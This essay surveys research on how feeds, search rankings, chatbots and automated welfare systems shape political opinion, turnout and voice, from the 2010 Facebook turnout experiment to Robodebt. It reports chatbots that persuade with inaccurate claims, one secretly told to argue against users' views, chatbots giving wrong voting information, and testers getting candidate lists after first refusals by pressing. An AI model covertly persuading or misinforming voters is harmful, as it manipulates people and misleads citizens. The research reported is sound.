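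Feedback can make an effect grow after a study ends, or change its direction. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a large short-video platform's campaign to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform showed a random group of users short videos in which celebrities urged them to rest. During the campaign week, the group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks afterward.

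Luo and colleagues argue that the effect lasted because the recommender had previously shown some users too few celebrity videos to detect their interest. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender kept suggesting similar videos afterward. A study that ended with the campaign would have missed the lasting part of the effect. The experiment concerned screen time, but a temporary boost for election information might also give a feed data on which users respond to politics.

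The fourth reason is spillover. *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Trencséni, 2026) calculates how much an ordinary test misses when users post more because their friends do. Suppose a new feature leads each user who has it to write one extra post, and each extra post prompts that user's friends to write half a post between them. Those posts prompt another quarter of a post, and so on. If everyone gets the feature, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or two extra posts per user.

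If the platform gives the feature to a random tenth of its users, each of them writes one extra post because of the feature and about 0.1 because of friends who also have it. Users without the feature also write about 0.1 extra because of their friends. The groups therefore differ by one post per user, which is half the effect of a full launch. If each post prompted 0.9 of another, the difference would be only a tenth of the full effect.

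Giving the feature to more users doesn't help, because spillover then rises equally in both groups. Running the test for longer doesn't help either, because the later rounds of posts also reach both groups equally. On networks where a few accounts have very many friends, the same response per friend produces a larger total effect, and the test misses more of it. Trencséni checked these results on simulated networks, the largest with a billion users. The model describes posting, and political opinions may spread much less readily or provoke a reaction against them.

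### The 2010 Facebook experiment

The best-known measurement of political spillover is reported in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012). On 2 November 2010, the day of the United States congressional elections, the experiment randomly assigned every adult American who opened Facebook to one of three groups. About 60 million people saw a message at the top of their feed that encouraged them to vote, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and the faces of up to six friends who had already pressed it. 611,000 people saw the same message without the faces, and 613,000 saw no message.

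Bond and colleagues then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with faces than among those who saw nothing. The message without faces had no measurable effect. Applied to the matched users, that difference is about 25,000 votes. The records came from states with roughly 40% of the country's registered voters, so scaling up to the whole country gives about 60,000.

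Bond and colleagues measured the spillover by comparing the friends of people who had seen the message with the friends of people who had not. The message was assigned at random, so the two sets of friends should otherwise have been alike. Each close friend who had received the message made a user about 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote. Close friends were the people a user interacted with most on the site, about ten of the average user's 149 friends. Other Facebook friends had no detectable effect on turnout. Across the whole network, the effect of close friends added about 280,000 votes.

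The total was therefore 340,000 votes, 5.7 times the direct effect. Comparing only people who saw the message with people who did not would have missed more than 80% of those votes. Even so, the total was about 0.14% of the voting-age population. This figure also covers only turnout, since the message favoured no party and the records don't show how anyone voted.

The multiplier of 5.7 is much less certain than it looks. The direct effect has a standard error of 0.17 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.72 points, or roughly 9,000 to 110,000 votes. If we hold the friends' votes at 280,000, the multiplier could be from about 3.5 to over 30. The 280,000 figure is also an uncertain estimate.

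Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election, when campaigns were already urging almost everyone to vote. The direct effect was 0.24 points, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.44. They estimated 90,000 direct votes and 180,000 through close friends, so the total was three times the direct effect. In both experiments, more of the effect came through friends than directly, but the size of the difference varied.

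*Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) explains that users who saw the banner in 2010 could also see posts in their feeds about friends who had voted, so researchers could not separate the two influences. In the 2012 experiment, Facebook assigned the banner and the posts independently. Having a close friend who received the banner raised turnout by about 0.1 percentage points, while having one who received the posts made no clear difference.

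Voting also spreads without a platform. *Social networks and voter turnout* describes an experiment by Nickerson in which canvassers spoke to one person in households with two registered voters. About 60% of the increase in that person's likelihood of voting passed to the other person. Some of Facebook's effect on voting probably also spread face to face, which a platform's data cannot record.

### Other methods

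The main methods for studying an algorithm's influence answer different questions.

| Method | What it can identify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Audit with test accounts | What the algorithm shows to accounts that behave differently | Shows nothing about how people respond |
| Individual randomized trial | The effect on one person while most others carry on as before | A simple comparison of the groups omits spillover |
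| Staggered roll-out | The effect on a community of getting a platform or feature before others do | Early and late communities may differ in other ways |
| Cluster trial | The effect on whole towns, schools or online groups, including spillover inside them | Needs many clusters, and people have contacts outside their own |
| Simulation | What would happen to a society if the model's rules were right | Depends on those rules and on the data behind them |

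Audits are most useful together with an experiment. An auditor could create a few hundred accounts, have half of them watch cooking clips and half watch local news, and record how far down each account's feed the hospital report appears. A display experiment like the one on Google could then measure how many readers the report loses for each place it drops.

Staggered roll-outs let researchers compare communities that have joined a platform with communities that have not, which is closer to the question in the public debate. Facebook opened to American colleges at different times, and researchers used the timing to estimate its effect on students' mental health. The estimate includes effects that spread among students on the same campus. It is valid only if, without Facebook, mental health at the earlier and later colleges would have followed the same trend. The method cannot work when a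 change reaches everyone at once.

Cluster trials avoid that problem by choosing the communities at random. Researchers have done this with Reddit's discussion groups and with municipalities, and *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* describes field experiments in which researchers planted campaign signs in randomly chosen voting precincts. On a social network, software can first sort users into clusters that have many friendships within them and few between them. Platforms use this method to test their own products, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, but when platforms have studied politics jointly with academics, they have randomized individuals.

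The main drawback of cluster trials is the loss of precision. People in the same town resemble each other, so a thousand voters in one town provide less information than a thousand scattered across the country. By the formula for correlated opinions, a million voters in 1,000 towns of 1,000 each, with a correlation of 0.05 within towns, provide as much information as about 20,000 independent voters. If turnout is around 50% and half the towns get the treatment, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for a million independent voters. An effect the size of Facebook's in 2010 would be too small to detect. Adjusting for past turnout would help, but the trial would still need a very large number of towns.

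Simulations can connect a result about individuals to an outcome for society. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of community notes, fact-checks that platform users write and attach to misleading posts. In trials, the notes made people noticeably less likely to share such posts. But when researchers put that reduction into a model of how posts had spread during the 2020 American election, exposure to misinformation barely fell, because posts by influential accounts had reached most of their audience before a note appeared. Later observations of the real system also showed that the notes came too late to make much difference. Anyone relying on the trials alone would have overestimated the notes' effect on society.

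### The case for individual trials

Because individual trials assign people at random, they can distinguish social influence from other reasons people behave alike, which most alternatives do not. Taylor and Eckles (2017), in *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks*, point out that friends often behave alike because similar people become friends and because the same events affect them. If a factory closes and a whole street turns out to vote, an observer may wrongly think that the neighbours persuaded each other.

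These trials are also well suited to some questions. Someone deciding whether to take a break from social media will still live among people who use it, so the local effect is what they need to know.

In the debate that Felton describes, the trials' defenders also argue that if social media were the main cause of teenagers' worsening mental health, quitting should produce larger improvements than the small ones in most trials. Applied to politics, the argument would be that if feeds were transforming public opinion, changing a person's feed for a few months should noticeably change their opinions.

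Felton replies by comparing the situation to a badly ventilated block of flats full of heavy smokers. A resident who quits still breathes the neighbours' smoke, so even if one person gains little by quitting alone, smoking in the building may still do a lot of harm. Likewise, a person with a new feed still talks to friends who have the old one, reads newspapers that choose stories with the old feed in mind, and votes for politicians who campaign on it.

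This reply convincingly rebuts an argument against large effects on society, but it is not evidence that such effects exist. Bak-Coleman and colleagues go further and expect individual trials to underestimate effects in general. That seems likely where people imitate each other, as with turnout, but less so where they compete. If a platform showed a few thousand voters more of one party's videos, the other parties would probably not notice. If it did so nationwide, they would complain, spend more on advertising and win back some of the votes, so the small trial would have overestimated the effect.

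Trials that randomize individuals can also measure some spillover. Bond and colleagues assigned the message person by person and still found an effect on friends, because they had Facebook's data on who knew whom. Their multiplier allows a rough estimate of the total effect in other trials. If a trial rules out a direct effect on voting of more than 0.2 points, and the total is three to six times the direct effect, then the total is at most about 1.2 points. That could decide a close election, but it would not transform a country's politics. The calculation assumes that opinions spread about as easily as turnout did on two election days, and it leaves out effects that build up over years.

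## How much do feeds, search results and chatbots change political opinion and voting?

Political opinion, turnout and vote choice are separate outcomes, and researchers know far more about opinions than about votes. Researchers can survey people's opinions before and after an experiment. In the United States, public records show who voted, but ballots are secret, so researchers who study individuals have to rely on what people say about how they voted. An opinion can also change without affecting a vote. The woman who missed the report on the hospital closure might have been angry about it and still voted for her usual party.

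### The experiment on X

The best evidence that a feed can shift opinions comes from X, formerly Twitter. In 2023, X's users could choose between a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which adds posts from other accounts and reorders them all. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on one of these feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. They did this without X's cooperation, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

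Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore test the effects of switching the algorithm on and off. The table shows the change in percentage points, compared with people who kept their original feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
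| Prioritises issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching off are. Gauthier and colleagues also combined the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile. Switching off left it practically unchanged. A small sample is unlikely to explain this, because about three times as many people took part in that half of the experiment.

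Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that opinions on current issues change more easily than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

To find out why switching off the algorithm had so little effect, Gauthier and colleagues compared posts in the algorithmic and chronological feeds. Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts were 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, while posts by news organisations were 58% less common.

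People who switched the algorithm on started following more conservative activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds contained about 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. They would keep seeing those accounts if they later turned the algorithm off, which could explain why removing the algorithm did not restore earlier opinions.

But the people who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news than the rest. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but they could not rule out that other traits explained it, such as a stronger wish to control what they see.

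The size of the effects of switching on is uncertain because the estimates come from only about 1,200 people. The interval for Republican priorities, for instance, runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points. Republicans and Independents seem to account for most of the change, while Democrats' views hardly moved. The political outcomes are all survey answers, and the results cover one platform in one summer.

The algorithm showed a larger share of conservative posts to users on both sides. Among the political posts that Democrats saw, 9.3% were conservative with the algorithm and 5.4% without it. For Republicans and Independents, the shares were 54.2% and 52.4%. A shared lean like this can accumulate over many decisions, but the experiment cannot show whether anyone intended it. An earlier study that Gauthier and colleagues cite found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced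 it in 2016, six years before Elon Musk bought the platform. The algorithm also strongly favoured popular posts. Posts in the algorithmic feed had on average nearly five times as many likes as posts in the feed without it, so the political lean may partly be a by-product of maximising engagement.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no such effects on opinion. During the 2020 American election, Meta, their owner, and outside academics tested changes to the feeds of consenting users. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for three months, in a study of about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political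 posts, including more from untrustworthy sources. But their polarisation, political knowledge and attitudes did not change detectably.

Other experiments in the project changed Facebook's feed more selectively. When Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts, users saw less political news and knew less about current events, but their attitudes stayed the same. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight sets of attitudes, including opinions of the candidates and belief in false claims.

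Researchers disagree about what these results mean. Feeds may matter little because political attitudes are stable and people hear about politics in many other places. Gauthier and colleagues suggest another explanation. Meta's participants were already using the algorithmic feed, so the main experiment tested only the effect of switching it off, and switching it off had no effect on X either. If Facebook's algorithm had influenced whom people followed years earlier, three months without it might not have undone that influence.

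The X results make this explanation plausible, but they don't show that Facebook's algorithm had ever changed anyone's opinions. To test that directly, researchers would need people who had never used the algorithmic feed, and Facebook had few such users by 2020.

The experiment's timing is also disputed. Meta introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter to the journal *Science*, that these measures made the algorithmic feed unusually trustworthy during part of the experiment. If so, the comparison may not show what the normal algorithm does. This objection is strongest for the findings about untrustworthy news. It is weaker for those about attitudes, because the experiment had already run for more than a month before election day.

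Michael Wagner, an outside academic who observed the project, judged the research rigorous but called it "independence by permission", because the academic researchers depended on Meta for data and for knowledge of its systems. The experiments also changed individuals' feeds while most of their friends kept the ordinary feed, so the results leave out most of the effects that spread from one person to another.

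### Moving hostile posts up or down

A more targeted change to the feed did affect polarization. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder X feeds during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. The extension moved these posts down the feed for some of the 1,256 participants and up for others.

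After ten days of feed reordering, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more felt about two points colder. These changes are small, but the reordering was brief. Nobody knows how long they would last, or whether they would grow if the reordering continued.

This result is compatible with the studies of X and Meta, which found no detectable effect on affective polarization. Replacing a whole algorithm with a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may offset others. On Facebook, for example, the chronological feed had more political content but fewer uncivil posts. Piccardi and colleagues changed only one thing about the feed. Their experiment shows that a platform could alter how people feel about their political opponents by changing how it ranks posts, even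 though the algorithms that X and Meta actually used had no detectable effect on those feelings.

### Search results and undecided voters

Researchers have reported much larger effects from experiments on search engines, though under artificial conditions. Epstein and Robertson described the best-known experiments in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (2015). They recruited 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants stated their voting preference before and after reading about the candidates on a mock search engine that placed pages favourable to one candidate at the top. Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more, often without people noticing the bias.

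That percentage is easy to misread because it is the increase in the number of people who support the favoured candidate. If 50 of 100 undecided voters prefer her beforehand and 60 do afterwards, the increase is 20%, but her share rises by only 10 points. If a tenth of the electorate is undecided and all of them use the same biased search engine, she gains one point overall. In a real campaign, undecided voters would also hear from rival candidates, friends and the news.

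Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues, 2017) reported a shift of 39%, close to the 37% in one of the original experiments. Warning people about the bias reduced the shift to 22%, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 14%. Alternating pages that favoured each candidate eliminated it.

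Draws and colleagues (2021) found in *This Is Not What We Ordered* that opinions changed by similar amounts whatever the order of search results. They gave people with mild opinions on five debated topics a balanced set of results and varied only which side came first. People did tend to move towards the view supported by most of the pages they had opened. Ranking may therefore influence opinion mainly by determining which pages people read, and the Google experiment by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that a page's position strongly affects whether people read it. The topics also differed, and people probably have firmer views on a familiar debate than on a foreign politician they have just looked up.

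It is unclear how biased real search results are. Gauthier and colleagues cite several studies that found little evidence of "filter bubbles" on Google, in which users see only results that suit their existing views. But these findings do not rule out a slant that all users share, which would be less likely to cancel out than different slants for different users.

### How persuasive chatbots can be

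Chatbots instructed to persuade can change political opinions considerably. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in which 76,977 British adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. They were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up on one model and found that 36% to 42% of its effect remained after a month.

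The models were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. Adapting the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. These results suggest that a chatbot could give everyone similar arguments and be almost as persuasive, though much of the public worry about AI persuasion is about personalised messages.

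More information also tended to mean more errors. Across all the conversations, 81% of the claims were accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, with almost 30% of its claims inaccurate. But the false claims do not seem to be what persuades people, since telling one model to invent facts made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

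Developers can change how persuasive a model is without making the model bigger. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by about 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues could not see what OpenAI had changed, but the comparison suggests that a routine update could alter how millions of users respond to political arguments, even if the developer had other goals.

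In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One that argued for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The effects in Canada and Poland were around ten points. Even the American effects were larger than researchers typically find for video adverts, and roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

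In all three countries, chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. This happened even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful, according to a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025). Participants also knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the effects might be different in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

### Chatbots in everyday use

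Few people outside experiments spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under more natural conditions. They built a general-purpose chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the topic came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot for those eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

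Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues then treated the survey question about a payment of $1,500 a month as a referendum. On that measure, secret persuasion changed the vote by about 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

One reason for the difference is that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Even then, 40% never encountered the subject, and it appeared in only about 3.4% of conversations.

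The mentions also had little effect. Among people who received at least one persuasive message because of the secret instruction, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose normal conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but their opinions did not change more. The chatbot typically wrote 54 words about basic income in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open debate.

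Users also became slightly suspicious of the secretly persuasive chatbot. They rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they did not use it noticeably less during the experiment. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to persuade people both strongly and secretly. A chatbot that raised politics more often or argued harder would be easier to detect.

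The chatbot pushed supporters and opponents of basic income in opposite directions, so the experiment, like performative power, measures only how far individuals moved and not, directly, a shift in public opinion. A company with a political aim would push everyone the same way. Opponents whom the chatbot tried to win over moved by 0.057 standard deviations, and supporters whom it tried to put off moved by 0.022, so a campaign in favour might have done somewhat better.

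The study also covered only one issue. A popular model with a slight, unintended lean would probably have even less effect on any single issue, but it could affect many issues for years. The large persuasion experiments don't measure this, because in them researchers tell the chatbot which side to take. Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors would have more chances to notice a broad lean.

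### Voters who consult AI

In a survey of 2,140 American adults, 21% said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The polling centre AP-NORC ran the survey in late September 2026, about six weeks before the midterm elections. Smaller shares had used or planned to use AI to find out how to vote (12%), find out how to register (10%) or decide whom to vote for (10%).

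Election questions are nonetheless a tiny part of what people ask chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that, in the last week of September 2026, elections and voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and requests for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. These figures could be consistent with the survey. If one user in ten asks for voting advice once in 300 conversations, and nobody else does, such requests make up about 0.03% of the total.

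The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describes tests of seven AI products with questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In October, 13.9% of answers about how, when and where to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. Claude and Copilot together produced three quarters of the clear errors across all election questions.

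Language models often make the same mistakes, but here errors depended more on the product than on the question. A voter who knew which products were reliable could therefore reduce the risk by switching to one of them. The products failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

McQue (2026) reported the results for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the testing used Claude's developer interface. Innovating for the Public Good replied that it had run its own comparison and found similar answers on the public website.

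Other tests in 2026 also found high error rates. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that nearly a third of voting answers in one study were incomplete or outdated. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides in which leading chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 13.9% because the tests used different standards, and an incomplete answer is not always misleading.

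NPR also tested whether chatbots would recommend candidates in New York races. Bot Mutiny reports that all five chatbots refused at first. When the testers said they were in a hurry or asked again, all except Google's Gemini gave a fictional liberal voter and a fictional conservative voter lists of candidates that matched their stated preferences. Such advice may help people vote more consistently with their own views, and it need not favour either party overall. None of the chatbots gave a list to a fictional independent voter, whose vote they might have been more likely to change.

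The effect of chatbots on voters depends on what people would have done otherwise. Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that few voters would spend hours researching candidates at the county clerk's office. He said that a year earlier he would have recommended an ordinary internet search over AI, but the tools had since become more accurate. He also warned that chatbots probably favour candidates who appear more often in the local press and on social media. In response, campaigns publish material in formats that chatbots tend to use, such as bullet points.

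### Turnout and vote choice

Evidence that algorithms change turnout is limited. The message that Facebook showed in 2010 increased it slightly, but that was an explicit appeal to vote, unlike the ordinary ranking of posts. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott and colleagues, 2024), randomly chosen users left one of the platforms for six weeks before the election. Their turnout barely changed, and the estimate was precise. Changing the order of posts a person sees probably affects turnout even less than leaving Facebook does, at least while that person's friends stay on the platform.

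Wrong voting information could also reduce turnout, though no study seems to have measured this. Suppose the 12% of adults who use AI to find out how to vote each ask one question, and 5.9% of the answers are misleading. About 0.7% of adults would then receive a misleading answer. If a tenth of them did not vote as a result, turnout would fall by about 0.07 percentage points, half the increase that Bond and colleagues attributed to Facebook's message. The real figure could be higher or lower, since some people check the answer elsewhere and the 5.9% does not account for how many voters use each product.

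There is even less evidence on vote choice. Gauthier and colleagues note that leaving Facebook in 2020 may have reduced Trump's net votes, based on what participants later reported. This fits the conservative shift on X, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold that Allcott and colleagues had set in advance. The X experiment took place more than a year before the next presidential election and did not measure votes. Because it left party identification unchanged, and most Americans vote for the party they identify with, any effect on votes was probably smaller than the effect on opinions. Lin and colleagues measured voting intentions, and the referendum on basic income was hypothetical.

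Small effects could still decide a close election. Suppose every chatbot favoured the same candidate, and this changed the votes of one in twenty people who use AI to decide whom to vote for. If 10% of voters use AI this way, 0.5% of all voters would switch to that candidate, and the margin between the two candidates would change by one percentage point. The NPR test does not suggest that chatbots currently lean this uniformly.

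Official results could provide better evidence than surveys, because they show how each precinct voted even though individual ballots are secret. A trial could randomly assign whole towns to different feeds and compare their official results. But even with a million voters in a thousand towns, it could reliably detect only effects of about two percentage points or more, and many elections are decided by smaller margins.

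## Does automated administration change who has a political voice?

An automated decision can affect an election without changing anyone's opinion. A wrong match between two databases can remove a citizen from the electoral register. A wrongly delayed payment may also lead a claimant to avoid public offices and perhaps polling stations. Nobody counts the people who give up on politics in this way, though election officials can count cancelled registrations.

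### How discretion moves to the designers

Officials who deal with the public have always made policy in a small way, because they have to fill the gaps that laws leave. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called these officials street-level bureaucrats. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers took over this role in large Dutch agencies, starting with student grants.

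Officials at the grants department once decided each application largely as they saw fit. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that the student could pay for his own education. The department brought in computers in the mid-1960s. It had to standardise each step before it could automate the next, so the officials' freedom kept shrinking. By the early 1980s, they mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, the computer made the decision and printed the letter, and a person looked at an application only if the student objected.

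In what Bovens and Zouridis call a screen-level bureaucracy, the remaining staff mostly enter forms into a computer. It becomes a system-level bureaucracy when applicants enter their own data and software handles every routine case from start to finish. The Netherlands also automated its speeding fines. Until 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Since then, cameras have recorded most offences and a computer has sent out a fixed fine.

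In such an agency, discretion lies with the system's designers and the lawyers who advise them. They choose definitions, settle vague terms and decide which databases to link. For example, the designers of the student finance system turned the rules on travel expenses into one particular formula, which an administrative court later rejected. Bovens and Zouridis argue that such work is closer to writing rules than to applying them, so parliament should be able to check it. Dutch politicians approved the budgets and legal changes but never openly debated whether they wanted the agencies to change in this way.

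Suppose a law on housing benefit doesn't say whether a lodger's rent counts as income, and 100,000 claimants have lodgers. If 400 officials handle 250 of these files each, and each official is equally likely to read the law strictly or generously, about 50,000 claimants lose money, give or take 2,500. If one designer makes the choice for everyone, either nobody loses money or all 100,000 do. In the variance formula, the correlation between decisions has risen to 1.

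A designer can take money from 100,000 households by filling in a definition, while a parliament would probably debate a proposal to do so. But a single reading of the law is easier to find than 400 readings, and one court ruling can correct it for everybody.

This account fits large agencies that apply if-then rules to thousands of similar cases. Bovens and Zouridis leave open whether it extends to teaching, nursing or policing. In an update, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) add that these agencies now also use data science to decide where to intervene. The two best-known failures of automated welfare involved both types of system. Australia's Robodebt used a simple formula, and the Dutch childcare benefits office used a score learned from data.

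### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme in which the Australian government looked for welfare overpayments. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and worked roughly as follows:

1. Software compared the yearly income in a person's tax record with the earnings that the person had reported while on benefits.
2. If the two didn't match, the welfare agency asked the person to explain the difference.
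3. If the person didn't reply, or couldn't supply payslips, the software spread the income evenly over the period of employment, often a whole year of 26 fortnights.
4. The software recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and raised a debt for any apparent overpayment.

The fault is in the third step. Suppose a student had no work and claimed benefits from July to December, then earned A$26,000 and claimed nothing from January to June. She owes nothing, but averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 when she was on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200, the software calculates that she was overpaid A$400 in each of those fortnights and bills her for A$5,200. For people who moved between benefits and work, averaging always shifts earnings into the months on benefits, so these errors tended to create debts and could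 not cancel out.

The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Officials had previously investigated mismatches themselves, for instance by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. Some could not respond because of disability, disadvantage or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, and the government passed some debts to private collectors. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week in late 2016 because staff no longer had to investigate each case.

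Australian law based the benefit on a person's actual earnings in each fortnight. The official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), therefore found the scheme unlawful as well as inaccurate, according to a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA (2024). The Prime Minister's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission's verdict that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal".

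Mortgage Business, a trade publication, reports unlawful debts of A$1.73 billion against more than 400,000 people, while the prime minister's statement refers to more than 500,000 victims. When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it put the number of people at about 433,000 and found that the government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

The public was heavily criticising the scheme by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going for almost three more years, according to the summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Many tribunal decisions rejected income averaging in that time. Each decision settled only one person's debt, and the government did not appeal, so no higher court ruled on the method until 2019.

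The software did sums that any clerk could have done. Automation contributed by removing the human check and making it easy to repeat the mistake hundreds of thousands of times. People made the other choices. Officials conceived the scheme and put it to two ministers in February 2015, according to a passage from the inquiry's report quoted on the blog North Coast Voices. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, found that government lawyers had already advised that averaging did not fit the law, and that the Cabinet approved the scheme without knowing this. Elected ministers therefore decided to pursue overpayments, but parliament never voted to replace fortnightly income with average income, which the software did in practice.

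### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the state pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and checks the amount later. From 2013, the tax administration's benefits office used a self-learning model to score applications for risk. Those with the highest scores went to an official for a manual check. *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a report by Amnesty International, found that the official received no explanation of the score, and that the model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that the office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

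The official could stop the payments and ask for proof of every cost. The office then applied an all-or-nothing rule. If a family had €10,000 of childcare costs, received €9,000 and paid only €800 of its €1,000 share, it could have to repay the whole €9,000. If the office judged that parents had acted with intent or gross negligence, they could not get a normal repayment plan, so some lost their savings or homes.

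In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law and blamed nearly every institution involved. The benefits office had treated parents as fraudsters, ministers had pushed for a tough approach, parliament had passed a law with little room for individual circumstances, and the highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

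The government resigned on 15 January 2021, when the number of affected parents was estimated at about 26,000. By 2025, nearly 70,000 had applied for compensation, and the authorities had recognised roughly 40,000 as victims. In the election two months after the resignation, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party came first again, and he led the next government.

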